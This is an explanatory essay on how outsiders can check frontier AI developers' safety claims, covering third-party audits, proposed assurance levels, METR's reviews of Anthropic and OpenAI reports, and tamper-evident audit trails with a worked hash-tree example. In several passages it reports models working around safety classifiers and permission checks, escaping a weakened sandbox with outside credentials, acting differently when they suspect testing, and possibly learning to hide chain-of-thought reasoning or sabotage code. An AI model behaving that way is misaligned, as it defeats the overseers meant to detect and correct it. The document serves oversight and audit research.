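# Independent audits, audit trails and third-party governance for verifying AI safety claims

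## Safety claims and the three ways outsiders can check them

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the most capable today. They publish statements about how safe their models are, but outsiders have few ways to check whether these statements are true. Most of these claims appear in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its risks and the tests behind the company's conclusions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish both.

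A developer knows far more about its model than the people who rely on its safety claims, and it benefits when those claims are favourable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons such claims can be wrong. Staff may misjudge their own system, because nobody foresees every risk and close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also wants to release it soon, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Readers of the published results cannot see the exact test conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Buyers therefore struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, which can make much the same claims while spending less on safety work.

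Publishing everything would not solve this. Some details would help people who want to build weapons or break the safeguards, others are commercial secrets, and many are hard to understand without an expert's help. The practical problem is how to let a few people examine these details on behalf of everyone else.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Different safety claims need different evidence. The simplest claims are about how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations, Fable with stricter safeguards for general release and Mythos with looser ones for vetted users. Anthropic reports that during internal use the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with the checks switched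 off. Anthropic says these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outsider could test the model for such behaviour, but would also need the monitoring data to check the figure, which counts only what the monitors caught.

Even a reproducible result may not settle the wider safety claim. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model contained. The model could solve most of the more than 1,800 test scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges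 that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. An outsider who repeated the test and got 3.1% would confirm that figure but learn little about how the model behaves in the real world.

One kind of safety claim describes the tests a developer has already run. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of the 5.1 models itself. With the company Dyno Therapeutics, it compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 human participants on a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences. It also asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped them plan a chemical or biological attack. Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third gave it 0, a disagreement that an average would have hidden. Participants mostly used an earlier snapshot of the model without its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less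 capable than it is. Running the model again cannot show what the company did in August, so an outsider checking its account needs dated logs, prompts, scoring sheets and a list of every test, including those left out of the system card. The published account may also change. In the change log for its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) notes on September 22 that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added the new results in an appendix. OpenAI made the change openly, but a checker still has to know which version of a test a claim refers to.

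Outsiders checking a safeguard need to establish both that it exists and that it works. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its protections against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own framework, and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections in response. An inspector with access to the live system could confirm that such protections are running. Testing whether they work takes skilled attackers, and if the attackers find no weakness, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the attack was. The same limit applies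 to Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A model's answers show almost nothing about security against theft, so someone has to examine the company's own computers and staff access.

Outsiders have to check claims about procedure through records and interviews, because testing a model cannot show whether a company followed its own process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets out how it approves a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers from its models. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who answers for the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development or release. They must promptly report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term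 Benefit Trust, a body that can ask for an outside review. Minutes, approval emails and interviews would show whether Anthropic followed these steps, but not whether the decision was sound. Anthropic plans a third-party review of its compliance roughly once a year, covering only procedure.

The last kind of claim is a promise. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI-development activities. Nobody can verify a promise on the day it is made, but an outsider can save a dated copy, check later whether the company kept it, and meanwhile examine how binding it is. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for better safeguards, as "not hard commitments", and will grade its own progress. Companies can also change firmer promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first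 version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that approach. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace, and it now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it holds a clear lead. Four more versions followed by July. Some of the revisions added checks. In version 3.2, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

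Many of the most important claims combine several of these kinds with a judgement. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that was attributable to AI. When the company reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it could not say so with confidence. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, though one that he considers reasonably close in capability. More measurement would help, but the two sides also disagree about how sure a company should be before it says that a model is below a threshold.

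### Verification, evaluation, assessment and audit

People who write about checking AI systems use its basic terms loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" are often used interchangeably. This confusion causes practical problems. For example, "red teaming", or adversarial testing, can mean an open search for unforeseen harms, which calls for a wide range of testers, or an attack on one safeguard, which calls for specialists.

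In their 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, verification, assessment and audit. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, Anthropic was evaluating Mythos 5.1 when it set the model two long virology tasks and scored the answers at 0.81 and 0.87. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, which here could mean checking that those scores came from the snapshot and scoring rule Anthropic named. Assessment is the general word for work that involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a more formal, systematic and evidence-based examination. A qualified party looks at an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and reports whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. The report's assurance level is how much confidence it deserves,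 which depends on what the auditor saw and what they took on trust.

Much of the outside work on frontier models is evaluation under these definitions. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Even skilled testing of a model does not establish whether the developer's whole account of its safety is accurate.

Internal auditors are employees of the organisation they examine. They know where to look, and they leave documents that others can use later, but they answer to people with an interest in the result. External auditors come from outside the organisation, but they count as third parties only if they are neither the developer nor its customer and have no stake in the outcome. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree, depending on how much say the assessor has over which systems are examined, what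 questions it may ask, and what the public gets to read.

### An opinion, a record and a rule

In an external audit, the auditor examines confidential material and publishes an opinion that others can use without seeing the material themselves, much as a financial auditor does with a company's accounts. Auditors can test models, read minutes and interview staff, so they can in principle examine all five kinds of claim. But an opinion applies only as of a certain date, and a change to the software can make it misleading within days or weeks. An opinion is also of little use if it confirms a trivial claim, such as "We thought about safety before deploying this system", so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare developers with outside standards as well as with their own claims.

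An audit trail is a chronological record from which someone can later reconstruct what people and systems did. A tamper-evident log is an audit trail built so that any later change or deletion can be detected. Audit trails are usually compared to an aircraft's flight data recorder. An AI developer's audit trail might cover code changes, training runs, test results, approvals and model outputs. Such a record is most useful for checking claims about tests and procedures, where the dispute is over what happened. Someone still has to read it and judge whether the recorded decisions were careless.

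Independent bodies set rules and enforce them. The body may be a regulator, a standards organisation or an independent verification organisation. The last is a private body that a government recognises as qualified to check AI systems or developers. An example from American finance is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress established in 2002 to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and discipline auditors. A similar body could judge AI developers by standards they did not write and impose consequences for broken promises. It would still depend on auditors and records to learn what a developer had done.

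### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

This grouping draws on three papers that predate most of the documents described above; Anthropic's first safety framework dates from September 2023. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) appeared when more than 80 AI organisations had announced ethical principles and outsiders could not tell who followed them. It observed that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround flying, rather than an aircraft maker's publicity. It asked developers for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. It described ten mechanisms for supporting such claims, grouped into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional mechanisms included third-party auditing, the software mechanisms included audit trails, and the hardware mechanisms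 included secure chips and precise measurement of computing power.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits, and it doubted that a general licence for auditors would suit such a varied field. It also said that verification would not be enough. Some important claims cannot be verified, and governments and standards organisations would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

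Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes practices that organisations can use to make their products reliable, safe and trustworthy. Reliability comes from engineering practices, with audit trails listed first. Safety comes from management, through leaders' commitment to safety, internal boards that review failures and near misses, and public reports when things go wrong. Trust comes from independent oversight by regulators, standards organisations, product certifiers, accounting firms and insurers. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI* develops the approach into 15 recommendations for teams, organisations and industries. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents the scheme with government regulation as a fourth level.

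The following year, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) combined the pieces into one design built around independent audit. It proposed three principles: risk assessments before a system goes into use, audit trails for analysing failures, and adherence to the legal requirements of each jurisdiction. Auditors would apply rules with yes-or-no answers, and a national oversight board for each industry would settle doubtful cases. The design suited the systems it was meant for, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and trading software, each of which has a fairly definite job and an industry around it. A general-purpose model has neither, which makes it harder to say in advance what its risk assessment should cover or which industry's board should take charge.

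All three papers treated the tools as complements, and hardly anyone now proposes using just one, but people disagree about which deserves the most weight. Advocates of outside auditing argue that only independent experts with access to company secrets can judge the full range of safety claims. Those who prioritise tamper-evident records reply that later auditors can examine only what was recorded at the time and could not be secretly altered. Supporters of independent bodies argue that without common standards and licensed auditors, a developer can choose both the test and the examiner. Critics of relying on audits fear that a favourable report will make a system look safer than the evidence warrants.

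## The case for outside auditors with access to company secrets

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, makes the fullest case for outside auditors. It would give them deep access to a developer's confidential material. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that he has founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit to promote such audits. AVERI works on standards and tools and plans some pilot audits, but it does not aim to become the industry's main auditor.

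In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that people can support auditing however dangerous they think AI is. If AI is a normal technology, like electricity, it should get the kind of outside testing that was developed for electrical goods. If it is more dangerous than that, the case for auditing is stronger. Some of the more than 40 people who wrote the proposal have an interest in its success because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI models and could expect more work if auditing became standard.

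### Why publication and self-assessment fall short

So far, developers have rarely published enough evidence to settle doubts about their claims. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model developers and found only 21% directly verifiable from the information released with them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and no access to the developer's test setting. Clearer writing would remove some of these obstacles, so the figure does not rule out publication as a way to settle doubts.

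A case at OpenAI shows why some obstacles would remain. The company discovered that during the training of several recent models, the automated graders that scored a model's work could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People monitor models partly by reading this reasoning, and a model that loses marks for what it writes there may learn to leave things out. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. It then showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI.

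Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. When the reviewers asked for missing information, OpenAI added answers to their most important questions. But it would not publish how much reinforcement learning (training by reward) it had used, because that is commercially sensitive. Redwood considers this the most important fact still missing. OpenAI had shown that graders' scores changed very little when the graders could see the chain of thought, but even a tiny effect could teach a model to hide something if the training went on for long enough. Readers therefore can't tell how reassuring the result is without knowing the amount of training. Redwood found the evidence reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, and "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who suspects the company of reporting selectively. An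 auditor bound to secrecy could check the amount of training and publish only the conclusions drawn from it.

Brundage and colleagues use examples from other industries to show that self-assessment has a poor record. They blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification, which let commercial pressure override safety concerns. The United States made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. These cases were chosen because they are famous, so we cannot infer from them how often companies check themselves well. Brundage and colleagues also admit that outside auditors failed badly at Enron and Wirecard, which they attribute to auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. The evidence from AI is less dramatic but more direct. British and American government institutes tested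 models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

Companies in other fields already show their secrets to outsiders under strict terms. For example, a company considering buying another may appoint a "clean team" to read the confidential files, and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises or on computers it issues to them. Brundage and colleagues also expect that an auditor who works with several developers can compare their practices and pass on good ones, and that insurers that now refuse to cover AI risks would have a basis for pricing them.

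### Why a sound test can still mislead

An auditor can be right about what they examined and still give the wrong impression of how much risk the company creates. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines the wrong system. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research versions, copies customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, would not cover Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards.

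"Configuration drift" means that the product changes while the model stays the same. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot with a strict filter, and a week later the developer relaxes the filter or connects the chatbot to a new tool. The test result is still accurate for the version the auditor tested, but nobody uses that version any more.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help a user who spreads the task over several chats, and it may cause harm as part of an agent that takes a long series of actions with many tools. Testing the model alone can also overstate the danger, because strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low.

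A developer with good product security can still have poor company security. For example, it may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring while leaving its stored model weights poorly guarded. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

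The proposed remedy is to audit whole companies rather than individual models, a shift that *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) also discusses. Auditors would look at models and the systems around them, at computing hardware, and at governance, meaning who decides what and under which pressures. They need to look at hardware because an undisclosed training run still uses computing power, and at governance to judge how far to trust everything else they read. This is far from common practice. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and mainly tested models.

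### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits could examine all of this, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level. They propose four levels, called AI Assurance Levels. Each level in the table below includes the access given at the levels before it, and the dates are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What remains on trust | Readiness |
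|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its chain of thought and with safety filters on or off; organisation chart; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states, including that staff follow its written policies and that no relevant system is missing | Achievable now, with early pilots complete |
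| 2: moderate assurance | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance; checks that the audited model is the one in use | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
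| 3: high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; research on model internals; review of major decisions as they happen; accounting for computing power | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
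| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; physical facilities at short notice; full access for several independent teams | Verification of hardware, including destructive tests of samples; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | That nobody has an unknown method of evasion or can break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

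By one estimate, made with "very high uncertainty", a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and level 3 and 4 audits several million dollars a year.

The biggest step is between levels 2 and 3, because audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch errors, while levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deception as well. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. That would expose sloppy work, or a company that had published only its best results. But the auditor still sees only samples, and a deceptive company could keep damaging material out of them.

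To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that nothing is missing, so level 3 includes accounting for computing power. If the auditor can match nearly all of the company's computing capacity to known work, little is left for a large secret training run. Brundage and colleagues still think a very suspicious party would not rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring. They designed level 4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so for now even supporters of auditing are mostly asking for audits that assume the developer is acting in good faith.

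### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research supports outside scrutiny but thinks that proposals of this kind fail to separate two different jobs, which he calls fact generation and evidence analysis in notes on third-party risk assessment. Fact generation includes testing a model for dangerous capabilities or trying to break into a company's computers, while evidence analysis includes judging whether the evidence supports a developer's case for safety. He finds it "pretty weird" that people conflate the two so often, and names *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example.

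Part of his objection is about skills. He doubts that a team of security testers gains much from belonging to the organisation that makes the overall assessment. He also suspects that when the risks become serious, third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts, and the company should report the rest. Brundage and colleagues partly address the first point by proposing that a lead auditor take responsibility for the conclusion and hire specialists for particular tests. The second point is harder to reconcile with their proposal, because an analyst who gets most of the facts from the company can find gaps and bad reasoning but cannot rule out deception without a way to verify that those facts are genuine and complete.

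Even with more outside testing, someone would still have to analyze what the results imply about the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists three functions for third parties. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole argument for safety. In "robustness", they test the same claims with different methods of their own choosing, including attacks on safeguards. In "supplementation", they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. Repeating a test generates facts in Shlegeris's sense, while reviewing a method or an argument is evidence analysis. The Forum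 acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test, and that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

The Forum's account of outside assessment is narrower than what Brundage and colleagues have in mind. It treats such assessment as a complement to internal work, for developers to use "where appropriate" and with timing and depth that suit the case, and it does not cover broader auditing. In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA went somewhat further and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR noted that outside evaluators still have no uniform rules to follow.

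Researchers also disagree about what an assessor should do when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should assume the worst if the company has no good reason for refusing, as financial auditors may. Shlegeris agrees that making a best guess instead would reward companies for hiding bad news. But he says that if an assessor marks a company down for secrecy, readers can no longer take the rating at face value, and the company can tell its staff that the assessor has no idea what is going on. The website AI Lab Watch had this problem when it rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the site less credible as a result.

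### Two completed reviews

METR has carried out two reviews that show what outside experts can do with confidential material. Both were mainly evidence analysis.

The first review concerned sabotage, which Anthropic defines as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might plant hidden weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Their three main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

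For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR spent about two months checking whether the evidence supported the risk report's conclusion. Its staff read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, samples of data from tests of the model's behaviour and internal evidence about its capabilities. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of the argument's assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and followed up on the most important answers.

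One of these follow-up questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the auditors' case, since Anthropic's staff already had the relevant information but looked at it properly only because an outsider asked.

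METR agreed that the risk was very low, with three significant reservations. The model might hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing. It might also recognise tests and behave better in them, which would make the results less reassuring than Anthropic thought. And Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues, and Anthropic changed its report to address many of METR's points. METR also compared the public and confidential versions of the report, which ordinary readers could not do, and found the redactions reasonable.

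METR could not check everything it was told. It had asked to interview employees separately to compare their accounts with the company's answers, but had done only one interview by publication. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It cannot publish the checklist answers, and Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication, although it made no changes. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at level 1, which seems right because, although it caught an honest mistake, a single interview would probably not have exposed a lie.

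In the second review, METR (2025) examined OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI planned to do harmful training itself to find out whether an attacker could train the model further to reach the "High" level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. Because this work takes so many resources, OpenAI invited outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work.

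OpenAI gave METR a draft paper, details of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on another model. It limited METR's recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added to the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that mattered because a previous OpenAI model had beaten experts on three other biology tests but not this one. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight.

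OpenAI only partly adopted one urgent recommendation, the one about its criteria. METR asked what results would put a model at the "High" level. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it sets internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so METR helped to improve the tests without learning what result would count as dangerous. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

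In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but an auditor judging a model before its release would not have it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic document, on the risks from automating AI research.

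### Progress towards level 2

Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026 if people invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. By early December, developers and evaluators had tried several of the necessary parts, though separately.

On August 27 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation, in which the developer and the evaluator kept their secrets from each other. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains how it worked. Both sides submitted their confidential material to a sealed computing environment, which ran the test. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither evaluator could see the weights of Google's model, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses,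 so it could not train future models on them. Earlier trials of the same software had used only small systems that were not in commercial use. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model and not one of Google's most capable. The method solves one of level 2's problems but does not give an auditor the decision records and interviews that level 2 also requires.

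Evaluators have also begun to work inside companies. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in July and August. Researchers from METR and Redwood saw internal code and documents and found serious flaws, but they published only a summary and did not verify the fixes. A longer project followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months. They will test, for example, the claim that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. This project comes close to level 2 in length and access, but it covers one kind of risk and reveals little about the rest of the company's safety practices.

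### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do the auditing themselves on the necessary scale, although the British and American institutes show that public bodies can test frontier models well. Auditors need rare technical skills and have to keep up with models that change every few months, and most governments struggle to hire and keep such people. Brundage and colleagues also worry about governments having too much power, and think it safer for others to do the auditing because governments will already control regulation, enforcement and national security policy.

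They want governments to set minimum standards of independence and competence, accredit or supervise auditors, and punish negligent or misleading work. Without public rules, they warn, audits left to the market could become "compliance theater". Financial auditing already combines private auditors with public oversight. They also want the industry to find ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

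This division of labour is difficult for governments because an official who lacks the expertise to audit a frontier developer may also be unable to tell a good audit from a bad one. Brundage proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could pay staff more than the civil service does while still having the power to impose fines and withdraw accreditation.

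## The case for tamper-evident records

Outside auditors usually arrive after the events they have to judge, so they depend on what staff remember and say in interviews, and on documents the company may have prepared for the visit. Even honest people can mislead an auditor in these ways, as Anthropic did with its first answer to METR about training pressure on a model's chain of thought. Supporters of tamper-evident records want developers to log important events as they happen, in a form that nobody can later change without detection.

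Falco and colleagues credit flight data recorders with a pivotal role in making flying safe, and wanted something similar for automated systems. Two of them, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, had earlier proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. The data such a device should capture depends on the machine. A recorder for a medical device would need to log the time of every keypress along with the sensor readings. Financial firms already record every trade, but they may also need to record how a program contributed to the decision.

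Even in aviation, accident investigators need witness testimony and physical evidence as well as recorder data to work out what happened and why. They can check the testimony against a record made at the time. The comparison with AI is also weaker because regulators decide what an aircraft's recorder must capture, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to log.

### What a developer would record

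A trail that followed a model from training into use would cover at least:

- training runs, with their dates, data and computing power
- model versions, including those the company never released
- test settings and results, including failed and abandoned tests
- approvals, with the name of the approver and the evidence they had at the time
- releases, showing which customers got which version with which safeguards
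- changes to safeguards, such as a relaxed filter
- actions taken by AI agents inside the company or on behalf of its customers

An auditor could use these entries to check whether executives approved a risk assessment before or after a release, or whether the version that outsiders tested is still the one in use.

Agents need the most detailed records, because they can take thousands of steps over hours or days and the harm may come from the sequence as a whole. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action: the action the model proposed, the automatic rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent had drawn on, the versions of its software, and any other agent that had asked for the action. These separate fields make the record much easier to search. In simulated investigations,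 every result from a structured search was relevant. In plain text searches for the same things, about one result in 77 was relevant in one case and one in 13 in another.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's chain of thought, partly because its form varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator who suspected a model of sabotage would want to read that reasoning, so a developer would have good reason to keep it in its own audit trail.

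Even a long log may lack the records needed to settle a later question. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that people should start from the claim and work back to the records. To be checkable, a claim about an agent must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not checkable because it specifies none of these.

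### Hashes and hash chains

An ordinary log is a file that anyone with control of the computer can edit. To make edits detectable, engineers use a hash function, which turns a file of any size, even the weights of a large model, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always produces the same hash, changing even one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Someone who has kept only the hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

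Hashes also let a company commit to something without revealing it. For example, before its tests began, OpenAI could publish the hash of a document containing the capability thresholds that it did not disclose to METR, then show the document to an auditor afterwards. The auditor would hash the document, and if the result matched the published hash, would know that the company had not changed the thresholds after seeing the scores. The document would need to include a long random string, because otherwise outsiders could hash likely thresholds until they found a match.

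In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a current version in a system that controls what AI agents may do. Each row has a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, which the system computes from those two items and the row's contents. If someone edits row 500, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they also recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 501, so they would have to recompute every later row as well. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

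A person with full control of the computer could still rewrite every row from 500 onwards and produce a new, unbroken chain. To catch this, someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person cannot reach it. Chains are also slow to check, because proving that an old entry belongs means going through every entry after it.

### A Merkle tree worked by hand

A Merkle tree makes such proofs much shorter. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring pairs of results together, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the tree head, is left. It adds different marker bytes to the front of entries and pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

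Suppose a developer logs eight events: the end of a training run (1), the resulting model version (2), the settings for a safety test (3), the test result (4), an executive's approval (5), the release (6), a change to a safeguard (7) and an action by an agent (8). Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers. The rule for combining a pair is to multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add them, and keep the last two digits. Entries 3 and 4 have the hashes 80 and 35, which give 240 + 245 = 485, so their combined hash is 85. This rule offers no security, since anyone could work backwards from the answer, but the tree has the same structure as a real one.

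Now suppose the developer replaces the test result with a better one, which changes the hash of entry 4 from 35 to 58. The arrows mark every number that changes.

```
                                44→25
                        /                   \
              90→17                                82
            /        \                          /       \
       65              85→46               16              62
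      /   \           /     \             /   \           /   \
   12      47      80       35→58      61      19      28      54
   1       2       3          4        5       6       7       8
```

Only four of the fifteen numbers change, but one of them is the tree head. Anyone who wrote down the head, 44, before the edit can tell that the log has changed, although the head alone does not show where.

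To prove that the original result was in the log, the developer gives an auditor the entry and three numbers: 80, 65 and 82. The auditor hashes the entry to get 35, combines 80 with 35 to get 85, 65 with 85 to get 90, and then 90 with 82 to get 44. This matches the head, and the auditor did not have to read the other seven entries.

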